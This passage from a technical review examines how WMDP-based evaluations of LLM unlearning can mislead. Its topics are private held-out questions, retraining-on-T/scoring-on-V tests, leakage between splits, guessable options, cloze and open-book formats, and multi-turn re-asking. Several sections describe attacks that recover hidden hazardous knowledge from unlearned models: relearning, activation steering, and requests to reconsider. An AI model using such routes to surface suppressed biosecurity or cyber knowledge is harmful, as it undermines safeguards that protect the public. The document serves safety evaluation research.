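Some claims based on this test go further than the evidence. The paper cites it as showing that models with lower WMDP scores are "less capable for malicious use". In the launch announcement, Li and colleagues write that unlearning "successfully removes model knowledge" on the private questions, but they measured multiple-choice accuracy. Their linear probes used only public questions, and their jailbreak test used one reworded public question from each of the two subjects. They report no probe, jailbreak or retraining result for the private set, so the sensitive knowledge may still be in the weights. Ataee and Triantafillou's retraining of an RMU model suggests that the public biology knowledge was still in that model's weights.

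How much these gaps matter depends on how WMDP is used. Li and colleagues suggest that a model scoring above some threshold on WMDP could be flagged for closer evaluation, such as testing by biosecurity experts. The dangerous error would be to clear a model that scores low on WMDP but still knows the more hazardous material. They found no such model, but they examined only three unlearned models across the two versions of the paper. They also warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety.

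### Why the test is weaker on overfitting

The 122 private questions are much better suited to testing transfer than overfitting, because reviewers picked them out for being unusual. A transfer test measures whether forgetting carries over to more dangerous material, so its questions must differ from the public ones in hazard. To test for overfitting, the private questions would have to match the public ones in everything except their use in tuning.

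Suppose the bakery drafts 100 questions about its rye loaf, and the manager removes eight that give too much away. The engineers tune their method on the other 92. If the finished model fails all 100, the forgetting has probably reached the secret part of the recipe. But if it fails the 92 and gets most of the eight right, the engineers may have fitted their method to the 92, or the eight may concern details the method was always less likely to remove. To test for overfitting alone, the bakery should have drawn some questions at random and kept them from the engineers.

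Equal scores on the public and private questions can also hide overfitting. Overfitting makes the public score misleadingly low, but the private score could be just as low if the private questions happened to be closer to the forget corpus. The similar scores before unlearning suggest that the two sets were about equally difficult for the original model, but don't show that unlearning would disrupt both equally.

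There was probably little overfitting to find with RMU, even if the team chose its settings by benchmark accuracy. By a rough calculation, the lowest score among a hundred equally good runs on 1,273 questions would be about three points below their true accuracy. The real gap is likely to be smaller, because the runs all answer the same questions and so share some of their chance errors. A set of 122 questions is too small to reveal a gap of that size.

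The 122 private questions could show whether a method had only learned to fail particular published questions. That was never likely with RMU, but it is a real risk with Batorski and Swoboda's method, so a private-set score would be much more informative for their method.

Keeping the questions private also did little to improve the measurement in 2024. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B both came out in 2023, before WMDP, so neither could have seen even the public questions in training. Li and colleagues both tuned the method and held the private questions, so privacy did not separate those two roles. Nothing in the paper suggests that they used the private set in tuning, but they don't say when they first scored a model on it or how often.

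Private questions matter more for newer models, whose training data may include copies of WMDP with the answers marked. Part of a high score before unlearning could then come from memorised questions, and unlearning might lower the score by making the model forget those questions while it keeps its knowledge of biology. Questions that have never been online avoid this problem.

### Whether anyone can use the questions now

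A limited web search found no later method scored on the private set, though it may have missed a paper reporting such a result. Neither the paper by Li and colleagues nor the launch announcement identifies who holds the questions or explains how to request them or submit a model for scoring. The paper gives a general contact address at the Center for AI Safety, which is the obvious place to ask.

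Without access to the private questions, outsiders can't check whether the two scores stay close for newer models or more precise methods, or how many of the 122 questions still need to be secret. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed benchmark can't keep up with changing threats, and this applies to the private questions too. Some of the withheld facts may since have become common knowledge, and newer hazards are missing.

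The holder of the private questions could settle some of this by scoring other people's models and publishing only the results. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B and the code are already public. Scores on the private questions for that model and a few later methods, especially methods that score between 35% and 60% on the public questions, would test the proxy better than the 2024 comparison did.

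## How must questions be divided for the held-out part to be independent?

Holding out a random fifth of the WMDP questions doesn't make that fifth independent of the rest, because several questions can test the same fact. If one other question tests the same fact as a held-out question, there is an 80% chance that it was not held out. With two such questions, the chance that at least one was not held out rises to 96%. In the bakery example, "How hot is the oven for the rye loaf?" and "At what temperature does the rye loaf bake?" test the same fact, so an engineer who tunes on either question has in effect tuned on both.

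Questions can also share a skill. For example, practice on a few of the cybersecurity questions about a program's output may help with the others.

A leaked question can make an unlearning method look better or worse, depending on the test. If the test measures whether forgetting spreads to new facts, a leaked question makes the method look better, because it has already trained on that fact. If the evaluator retrains an unlearned model to see what knowledge returns, a leaked question makes the method look worse, because the retraining may simply teach the answer again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tried to design a retraining test without this leak and built a reduced version of WMDP for it.

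### Retraining on some facts and scoring others

Earlier retraining tests were hard to interpret because a model that regained the forgotten facts after training on them might have retained them in its weights or learned them afresh. Researchers tried to tell which had happened by counting training steps or limiting the number of examples, but they had no reliable figure for how fast a model without the knowledge would learn it.

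Deeb and Roger start with facts that the model knows, chosen so that knowing one doesn't reveal another, and divide them at random into two sets, T and V. The developer applies the unlearning method to both sets. An attacker then receives the unlearned model and the facts in T, and trains the model on those facts. The evaluator scores the retrained model on V.

Suppose the bakery's model still holds the rye loaf recipe but has learned to answer questions about it wrongly. Retraining it on part of the recipe, such as the oven temperature, may undo that learning, and the model will then answer questions about the rest correctly too. If the recipe is gone from the weights, retraining on the oven temperature won't help the model answer how long the dough rests.

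Their definition of removal compares the model with one from a slightly different world. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 and that the training texts had given that year instead. After perfect unlearning, the weights should not differ in any way that depends on the year. In symbols, an unlearning process $U$ removes the answer $Y$ from the weights $\theta$ if and only if

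$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero only when they are independent. The definition applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess. A model with some general knowledge of history could rule out a founding date a million years ago even if it had lost the actual year.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as a stand-in. High accuracy after retraining means that the weights still held information about V, provided that T didn't teach it. Accuracy near chance is weaker evidence, since a better attack might recover more. The best unlearning method, $U^*$, is then the one that does best against the strongest attack:

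$$U^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{U}\; \max_{\text{Attack}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T\left(U_{T\cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right]$$

$U_{T\cup V}(\theta)$ is the model after unlearning both sets. $\text{Attack}_T$ is whatever the attacker does to that model with the facts in T, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the accuracy on V over random divisions. The attacker chooses the attack that maximizes this average, and the developer chooses the unlearning method that minimizes the attacker's best result. Deeb and Roger mainly tested one attack, retraining on T, so a stronger attack might reach higher accuracy on V than they report.

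The test needs a control showing that training on T does not raise accuracy on V in a model that had learned neither set. Deeb and Roger ran this control on invented birthdays, which no model could have been trained on before. Their highest accuracy on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Their usual procedure takes the best result across six learning rates and six passes through the data. If they did that here, chance alone could account for most of the six-point difference.

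They report no such control for knowledge from pretraining, the main training on web text. That control would need a model that had never been trained on the facts, and Llama 3 had already been trained on most of them.

### Four sets of facts

Each set has 785 facts, divided into five parts of 157. Four parts (628 facts) form T, and the fifth is V. Deeb and Roger ran each test twice, with a different part as V each time, and averaged the results.

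| Set | Content | How it limits leakage from T to V |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Most dates say little about one another |
| MMLU | General exam questions | Whole groups of subjects go to T or V |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions | A filter removes near-duplicates and skill questions |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their birth years | A program draws the years at random |

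None of the first three is completely free of leakage. In Years, for example, the date when a war began narrows down the date when it ended. Random Birthdays has the least leakage but is the least realistic, because the model has to learn the birthdays in an extra round of training before it can unlearn them.

To make WMDP-Deduped, Deeb and Roger first removed skill questions by searching for stock phrases such as "What is the output". They then used an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. If two questions or their answers were too similar, they dropped one of the questions. They set a stricter limit for biology than for cybersecurity. They also read pairs that had only just passed and found none that seemed to concern the same fact.

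Only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions remained. Deeb and Roger say that most of the questions they removed were false positives, so the figure doesn't mean that three quarters of WMDP is repetition. They accepted this loss to make the remaining questions more independent. The loss also changes what the test measures, since a set without code-reading questions tests cybersecurity differently from the full set. An evaluator could keep more questions by grouping those that share a fact and placing each group entirely in T or entirely in V.

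Even a few duplicates can matter. An early version of Random Birthdays accidentally gave some names to more than one person, with different birth years, and retraining on that version recovered the forgotten birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and retraining no longer recovered most of the birthdays after two of the three unlearning methods. The reason isn't obvious, because a repeated name with a different year should teach the model a wrong answer rather than simply pass the right one from T to V.

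### What the retraining recovered

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. The methods were RMU; gradient difference, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set while training it normally on the retain set; and training on wrong answers. The main results include only versions of the model that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

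The unlearning used plain sentences, which GPT-4o had written from the questions, while the retraining and scoring used multiple choice, so that the unlearning would not target one format alone. Deeb and Roger report the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

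The original model gets the same retraining because training on T can raise accuracy on V without restoring any knowledge, for instance by making the model better at multiple-choice questions. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods, so most of what they seemed to remove was still in the model.

The rate's one flaw is that it doesn't subtract guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70% after retraining. An unlearned model that knew nothing would still get 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score. The 81% figure is lower than 88% but leads to the same conclusion.

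The MMLU result is the best evidence that leakage doesn't explain the recovery. In that test, T and V came from different groups of subjects, so training on T could have taught the model few of the answers in V, yet accuracy still returned nearly to its original level. Unlearning seems to have trained the model to fail broadly, in a way that retraining on almost any of the affected material could undo.

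Stronger unlearning didn't help much either. On Years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, which left the model with almost no measurable usefulness. Retraining still brought back most of the dates.

Random Birthdays was the exception. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, close to what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short extra round of training is less deeply embedded and easier to remove. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does with its fictional authors, can make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be at removing virology knowledge. They tested only one dataset of this kind, so this is still a guess.

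### Why the attacker may tune on V

V was not fully held out, because Deeb and Roger picked the learning rate that gave the highest accuracy on V and took the best score from six passes through T. Both choices favour the attacker. A real attacker would not have the answers to V and so could not select settings this way.

Reporting the best score among several attack settings is acceptable in a worst-case test, because the objective takes the maximum over attacks and a developer shouldn't get credit for an attacker's badly chosen learning rate. Luck can still inflate the score, since the margin of error for 314 answers is up to 5.5 points even before any selection. Some of that inflation cancels out in the recovery rate if the original model had the same choice of settings. The inflation is also too small to explain a return from near guessing to near the original accuracy.

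If a developer chose unlearning settings by accuracy on V, the method would instead look safer than it is, so the developer needs another set of questions for choosing them.

### When retraining can miss hidden knowledge

Retraining on T works if unlearning hides all the facts in a similar way, but unlearning could instead hide each fact separately. Deeb and Roger built such a case with Random Birthdays. They trained the birthdays into the first half of the model's layers and confined the unlearning to the second half, so the knowledge must still have been present. They also required the model to retain other birthdays from the same set, so the unlearning had to hide particular people's dates rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining on T brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back up to 83%.

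Building this model took many attempts, and a real unlearning method might scatter its changes more widely. Deeb and Roger accept that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on T might recover nothing even with every fact still there. So a low recovery rate, though hard to achieve, does not prove that the facts were removed.

The framework also doesn't suit skills. There is no obvious way to divide programming into two sets that share nothing, because practice on some programs helps with others. This limits how much we can learn from the test about cybersecurity, where a dangerous attacker needs skill as well as facts.

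### How later studies divided WMDP

Later researchers have kept the idea of T and V but not always the care over duplicates.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 80% of the questions as T and 20% as V. The questions come from WMDP-Deduped, and a further quality filter from earlier work leaves 203 on cybersecurity and 144 on biology. V therefore has only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions. The score is the average probability that the model gives to the right answer, which fluctuates less than a count of right and wrong answers but doesn't increase the number of facts tested.

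Retraining easily reverses changes along the directions in which a model's activations vary most, the dominant components. Xiao and colleagues therefore aim the unlearning at the remaining directions, the minor components. On the cybersecurity questions, RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining raised it to 54.6%. With the best existing combination they tested, the score after retraining was 37.2%, and adding their method lowered it to 31.6%. In biology, the same addition lowered the final score from 29.7% to 26.4%, a difference of about one question out of 29.

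They chose how many dominant directions their method should avoid by looking for low accuracy after retraining, so V was not fully held out from the developer. This choice probably helped little in cybersecurity, where the final score ranged only from 31.3% to 33.3% across the five values they report. In biology, the value they used in their main results was not the best one. But one value there gave 36.7%, worse than leaving the method out, so someone applying the method to a new subject without a V to consult might choose badly.

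Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, study how to slow harmful retraining. They split the biology questions into 1,020 for training and 255 for testing, and their description of the split doesn't mention removing duplicates. Two of their models give a rough idea of how much the training questions teach. The first, the original Llama-3.1-8B without any unlearning, rose from 48.2% to 60.9% on the test questions after training on only about 60 questions. Sixty questions are unlikely to contain the answers to an eighth of the test, so most of that rise probably came from practice with the format. Some of it was probably luck, because training stopped as soon as accuracy passed 60%.

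The other model's developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data. The model started at 40.8% and, in the fastest run, reached 61.8% after about 760 training questions. Either the filter had missed a lot or the model had learned some of the test answers from the training questions. Because the set still contains duplicates, it is hard to know how much each contributed. This may not matter much for comparing how quickly different defences fail, since the same questions are used for all of them. It matters more if someone cites the final accuracy as proof that knowledge survived unlearning.

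Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, randomly divide WMDP into parts called folds. They train the model to forget the first fold while keeping the others, then to forget the first two, and so on, so that each stage adds a separate block on the knowledge. An attacker who retrains the model on the last fold should remove only the last block.

The method seems to work in their tests, but they use the same folds for unlearning and for the attack, so the attacker's facts are divided exactly as the developer chose. A real attacker would probably have a mixture of facts from every fold. Qian and colleagues found that an attacker with the first fold recovers more than one with only the last, so a mixture might well defeat much of the protection. Deeb and Roger's objective averages over random divisions, which would guard against this if the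 developer didn't know the division in advance.

| Study | Questions | Division | Removal of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | 785, biology and cybersecurity | 628 in T, 157 in V | Yes |
| Qian and colleagues | WMDP | Random folds | Not mentioned with the division |
| Xiao and colleagues | 203 cybersecurity, 144 biology | 80% in T, 20% in V | Yes, with a further filter |
| Rosati and colleagues | 1,275 biology | 1,020 for training, 255 for testing | Not mentioned with the division |

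### Question, fact, source document or topic

An evaluator can divide a benchmark by question, fact, source document or topic. Each broader unit blocks more leakage but makes the two parts less alike. The table shows what could still leak between the parts in the bakery's case.

| Unit of division | In the tuning part | In the held-out part | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "How hot is the oven for the rye loaf?" | "At what temperature does the rye loaf bake?" | The answer itself |
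| Fact | The oven temperature | The resting time of the dough | Both facts are on one recipe card, which may be in the forget corpus |
| Source document | Questions from the rye loaf card | Questions from the rye roll card | Facts that both cards repeat, and the bakery's habits with rye |
| Topic | Bread | Cakes | The question format, and skills such as converting temperatures |

Dividing by question is the usual choice because it requires no knowledge of the subject. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) divided harmless facts about celebrities this way. They unlearned the facts, retrained the model on 10% or 30% of them and tested it on the rest. With RMU on a small Llama model, accuracy recovered from zero to 53% after retraining on 10% of the facts, and to 76% after retraining on 30%. The larger sample may have restored more of the hidden knowledge. But if several questions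 concern the same celebrity, it may also have taught the model more about the people in the test.

They also retrained on 1,000 general instructions, which could hardly have taught the model anyone's nationality. Accuracy after RMU then rose from zero to 14%. This test avoids the leak, but 14% is below the 33% that Yang and colleagues treat as random guessing, so the model may only have stopped avoiding the right answers.

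For a retraining test, questions must at least be divided by fact, because the test depends on T not revealing V. This may not be enough to test whether unlearning generalises, because the forget corpus may still contain the paper that a held-out question is based on. Dividing questions by source document solves that problem, but two papers can state the same fact, so it is still useful to check for duplicates afterwards.

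Qian and colleagues offer some evidence on larger units from a toy task. They trained a simple classifier to recognise patches of points on a plane, made it forget two groups of patches, and then retrained it on one group. When they assigned patches to the groups at random, relearning one group restored accuracy on the other to 93%. When they assigned whole clusters of nearby patches instead, accuracy recovered much less with every method they tried. Training at one point in this task also changes the classifier's answers nearby, so the higher recovery under random division probably comes partly from new learning and partly from stronger links between the hidden groups. Dividing by cluster reduces both, so a test divided this way could show low recovery and miss knowledge that a random division would have exposed.

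Division by topic has the same drawback, and it can also fail to measure what a developer wants to know. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of viruses may not want the method to affect knowledge of bacteria. Poor results on held-out questions about bacteria could then mean damage, whereas poor results on new questions about viruses would mean success. Topics also differ in difficulty, which makes a gap in scores between the held-out topics and the rest harder to interpret.

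### Facts that an attacker lacks and facts that a method never saw

The facts in V are hidden from the attacker, but the developer included all of them in the forget corpus. V can therefore show only whether a method removed facts it was trained to remove. Developers also need to know whether the method would remove facts outside the corpus, because no corpus lists everything dangerous.

To test whether unlearning generalises, the evaluator has to keep some facts out of the unlearning and then score the model on them without retraining. These held-out facts have to belong to the same subject as the unlearned ones, or there is no reason to expect the method to remove them, but they mustn't be the same facts reworded. In the retraining test, by contrast, V should share as little as possible with T.

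Deeb and Roger compared different kinds of unlearning text on WMDP-Deduped, including text on related subjects that did not necessarily contain the tested facts. RMU did better than gradient difference with such text, which suggests that its effect spreads further. That wider effect may only hide knowledge rather than remove it, though. They also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, which had not trained on the questions, and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

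The method in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) targets WMDP's biology material. About 35% of WMDP's questions are on biology, so the average over the whole benchmark would not be a score on unseen questions for a method like this. If unlearning lowered biology accuracy from 64% to 25% and left the other subjects alone, the average would fall by 13.5 points without any generalisation. The cybersecurity and chemistry scores would have to be reported separately, and a fall in either might be unwanted damage. New biology questions, based on facts outside the forget corpus, would be a better test.

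One experiment could test both removal and generalisation if the evaluator divided the facts into three sets. The developer would unlearn the first two and never see the third. Accuracy on the third set would show how far the forgetting had spread. The evaluator would then retrain the model on the first set and test it on the second to see whether the unlearned facts were still in the model. If accuracy on the third set also recovered, the method had probably hidden those facts rather than removed them. With the 785 questions of WMDP-Deduped, each set would have about 260 questions, and the developer would need another set for choosing settings.

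## Do results hold on questions written outside the public benchmark?

A held-out part of WMDP has the same writers and four-option format as the rest, and similar vocabulary. Testing whether a result depends on these features requires questions that differ in at least one of them. Few teams have scored unlearned models on such questions. When they have, the scores often changed substantially, sometimes in the method's favor. One model appeared to have less hazardous knowledge on an improved version of the test than on the public one. Others regained around half of their lost accuracy when the evaluator simply asked them to reconsider.

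### Three ways a public score can mislead

Suppose the bakery's engineers have unlearned the rye loaf recipe, and the model now gets 35% on the public questions.

After unlearning, a model may still answer four-option questions correctly by guessing from the wording. If the right option is usually the longest, a model that knows nothing about the subject can score above the 25% expected from random guessing, which makes the unlearning method look less effective than it is.

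An unlearning method may hide knowledge in one question format instead of removing it. For example, a model might fail the multiple-choice question "How hot is the oven?" but correctly complete "The rye loaf bakes at". Testing it only with multiple-choice questions would then make the method look more effective than it is.

Unlearning may remove only the facts that the public benchmark tests. With a recipe, for example, it might remove the oven temperature, which is on the public list, but leave the resting time, which isn't. The score would then be accurate for the listed questions but too low for the recipe as a whole.

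| Problem | Effect on the public score | Questions that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from the wording | Too high | The public questions with only the options shown, or with no options |
| Knowledge hidden in one format | Too low | The same facts in another format |
| Removal confined to the facts tested | Too low for the subject as a whole | New facts, from sources outside the forget corpus |

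Removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions tests for both guessing and hidden knowledge. A model that was guessing will do worse without them, while a model that had only learned to fail multiple-choice questions will do better. The original model has to take the same test for comparison, because questions without options are harder for every model.

### One changed option

Thaker and colleagues took the MMLU questions that accompany WMDP and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a name that appears often in the forget corpus. They kept the right answer in the same position and left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", because the new option might have been correct there.

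The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because an out-of-place virus is easy to rule out. The RMU version lost nearly 30 points on college biology and 28 on MMLU overall, which would take its MMLU score from 57% to about 29%. It lost less on college chemistry and virology, where its scores had already been close to chance. Thaker and colleagues also tested a variant of RMU with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to bring out unwanted behaviour and then trains against it. That variant scored below chance in every category they report.

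These questions test retained knowledge, so they don't directly show whether the hazard score is right. They do suggest how RMU lowers that score, since a single virus name seems to be enough to disrupt the model's activations. If so, the model may fail many WMDP questions because they contain such names, regardless of what it still knows. A random held-out split wouldn't reveal this, since its questions contain the same names. The bakery could check for this by asking about "the dark loaf" instead of "the rye loaf".

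Thaker and colleagues found a similar weakness on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They joined a question about an author the model should have forgotten with one about an author it should remember. A model that had never seen the first author should get only the second question right. They scored the second answer by how closely it matched the correct text.

The ECO filter and a method that trains the model to prefer refusals both did well on the remembered author alone but much worse on the pair, where both tended to refuse the whole request. Gradient ascent scored about the same in both cases, but its score on the remembered author alone was lower to begin with. In one example, ECO made the opposite error: it let the pair through, and the model named the author it was supposed to have forgotten.

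Thaker and colleagues got these results without acting as attackers. They used only ordinary questions on the benchmark's subject, and excluded nonsense strings and prompts optimised by a program. They also published both sets of altered questions, so later developers can tune models on them, and a good score will gradually become weaker evidence of unlearning.

### Questions a model can answer without reading them

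O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether WMDP's biology questions could be guessed. Always picking the longest option gets 46% of them right. When the team gave three large models the four options without the question, the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. If they had guessed independently at those rates, all three would have been right on only about 14%, so they were probably responding to many of the same cues. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the score of at least the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, because its reported training data ends before WMDP came out.

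O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a less guessable subset, which they call WMDP-Bio Robust.

They also made a fill-in version (a cloze test). The program shows the model the question without its options, then measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, corrected for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. They used OpenAI's o3 model to identify 197 questions that don't work in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. Removing these left 1,076 questions.

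The team built these sets to test data filtering, which removes hazardous texts before training. The model never learns the material, so filtering isn't unlearning, but it is a useful comparison because a low score on a well-filtered model is more likely to reflect a real lack of knowledge.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from WMDP's biology forget corpus, and the strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of them. The weak filter did the same for the main stage of training, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let some back in. The table gives accuracy in per cent. (Other tables in the paper give figures that differ by less than a point.)

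| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 less guessable questions | 1,076 fill-in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |

On the full public set, the weak filter lowered the model's score 42% of the way to the level of guessing. On the fill-in questions, it lowered the score 84% of the way, and the strong filter lowered it all the way. A reader who saw only the public score would have concluded that the weak filter left more than half of the knowledge in place.

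The filtered models still got about 34% on the less guessable questions, nine points above random guessing. The extra points may come from leftover knowledge or from guessing based on the answer options, because the selection removed only questions that all three large models got right from the options alone. Going by the published figures, Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, must have got 291 of the remaining 868 right without seeing the questions, which is also about 34%. It is probably a better guesser than the filtered models, so this doesn't rule out some leftover knowledge. Testing the filtered models on the options alone would help show how much of their score comes from guessing.

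The 405 guessable questions also measure some knowledge. When biology texts were filtered out, accuracy on these questions fell by 17 points with the weak filter and 24 with the strong one, more than on the other 868. Filtering should hardly have affected them if wording alone gave away the answers. A model that knows some virology can often tell which of four statements is true without seeing the question. Dropping these questions therefore removes some real evidence of knowledge along with a lot of guessing.

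Lack of practice with the multiple-choice format doesn't seem to explain the low scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 additional multiple-choice items, after removing any that their blocklist flagged. On the 868 questions, both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

### Ignorance and disrupted reading

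O'Brien and colleagues also applied Circuit Breaking to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, this method changes a finished model so that its activations on hazardous text become useless. It scored slightly lower than filtering on the 868 multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on the fill-in questions. Judging by the multiple-choice results alone, Circuit Breaking would seem to have removed more hazardous knowledge than filtering did.

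Another of their tests suggests a different explanation. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the biology forget corpus. The model being tested gets only the question in the closed-book version, while the open-book version adds the abstract, which contains the answer.

EleutherAI, one of the groups involved, reports in its *Deep Ignorance* blog post that the filtered model scored near chance on closed-book questions and close to the unfiltered model on open-book ones, so it lacked the facts but could still read. Models with both filtering and Circuit Breaking did badly even when the text provided contained the answer. Such models can't make much use of cues in the answer options either, which would explain why Circuit Breaking gave lower multiple-choice scores than filtering without having removed more knowledge.

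Further training on Wikipedia text supports this reading. It quickly restored the Circuit Breaking model's accuracy on the WMDP questions, although Wikipedia is an unlikely source for most of the answers. It didn't change the filtered models' accuracy.

An open-book version, in which the model is given a text containing the answer, is a useful addition to any new set of hazard questions. If a bakery's model can't find the oven temperature on a recipe card it has been given, its failure without the card is little evidence about whether it has stored the temperature.

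A second question format also helped O'Brien and colleagues interpret an attack on the filtered models. They searched for a change to the activations that would make the models answer 32 separate questions correctly, then applied it while the models answered the rest. The attack raised accuracy considerably on the multiple-choice questions but not on the fill-in ones. Recovered facts should have helped in both formats, so the researchers suspect the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

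The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the forget corpus with the facts changed, then mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of training. Surprisingly, this often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents shouldn't teach a model the correct answers, so the team suspects that they made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the questions. If so, a rise of a few points after retraining isn't always evidence that hidden knowledge has come back.

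### Asking the same question again

An evaluator can also look for hidden knowledge by keeping the question the same and changing the conversation around it. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, asked unlearned models WMDP's biology questions and then asked them to reconsider. The models got no hint about whether their first answers were right, so guessing should still give 25% accuracy.

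The table shows some of the Llama-3-8B results, in per cent. NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) is a milder variant of gradient ascent, and the version used here also trains the model normally on a retain set.

| Model | First answer | After a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 |
| NPO with retain training | 25.4 | 52.8 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 |

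A single request to reconsider restored between 39% and 66% of the lost accuracy in the six versions of Llama unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, and at most about 30% in Zephyr-7B. The request contains no biology, so the extra correct answers must have come from knowledge still in the model.

In their first answers, five of the fourteen unlearned models got either 317 or 318 of the 1,273 questions right. Such close agreement would be odd if each model were guessing separately, but would make sense if they were all giving the same letter to nearly every question. In that case, the unlearning had mostly damaged the models' ability to choose a letter.

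Pan and Wang's next test fits that explanation. They told the model that its answer was wrong and removed that option, leaving three, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. On the questions it had initially got wrong, the gradient ascent version of Llama chose correctly 68% of the time.

RMU remained effective in both tests. With the wrong option removed, the RMU versions of Llama and Zephyr were right 37% and 35% of the time, respectively. Pan and Wang doubt that these results reflect deeper removal of knowledge, partly because the Llama version rarely changed a wrong answer even when told it was wrong. Their doubt seems justified, since further training has restored the biology scores of other RMU models.

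They also asked the hazard questions at the end of longer conversations. In some, a simulated user first asked the model several sociology questions and told it the right answers. For the versions of Llama, even conversations unrelated to the biology questions in both subject and format restored part of the lost accuracy. If the earlier questions had come only from WMDP, the model might have learned something from their answers, but it can't have learned virology from answers about sociology.

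Changing the format can also expose knowledge that unlearning on multiple-choice questions doesn't hide. Thaker and colleagues mention the reverse case, a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books through sentence completions. Other researchers found that it still answered multiple-choice questions about them accurately.

Any set of questions can fail to distinguish a model that has lost knowledge from one that retains it but no longer shows it in its answers. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical on text in both languages. With further training on Korean, the bilingual model regained its ability much faster than the English-only model learned the language. Before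 that further training, a test of their answers would have given the two models nearly the same score, although the bilingual model retained knowledge of Korean.

### How few independent results there are

The table lists the main cases. Arrows run from the original or unfiltered model to the one with knowledge removed, and all scores are percentages.

| Model and method | Standard public score | Other questions | Score on them | Who wrote them | Published? |
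|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 (WMDP biology) | 122 sensitive biology questions | "Similar" to the public score | WMDP's writers | No |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 58.1 → 57.1 (MMLU) | MMLU with one option changed | About 29 after RMU | MMLU's writers, altered by Thaker and colleagues | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO with retain training | 66.9 → 25.4 (WMDP biology) | The same questions, asked again | 65.5 → 52.8 | WMDP's writers | Yes |
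| 6.9B model, weak filter | 52.8 → 41.2 (WMDP biology) | 868 less guessable questions | 43.2 → 33.9 | WMDP's writers, selected by O'Brien and colleagues | Yes |
| 6.9B model, weak filter | 52.8 → 41.2 (WMDP biology) | 1,076 fill-in questions | 36.3 → 26.8 | WMDP's writers, adapted by O'Brien and colleagues | Yes |
| 6.9B model, filtered | About 40 after filtering (WMDP biology) | 1,000 new closed-book questions | Near guessing | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The prompt is |

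Only one row has private questions, and only the last row has hazard questions by a new writer. Those questions aren't independent of the method, because they come from papers in the corpus that supplied the filter's list of terms.

There is a good deal of evidence about guessing and hidden knowledge, but very little about whether unlearning removes only the facts tested. A limited search found no published score for an unlearned language model on hazard questions written from sources that the developer never used.

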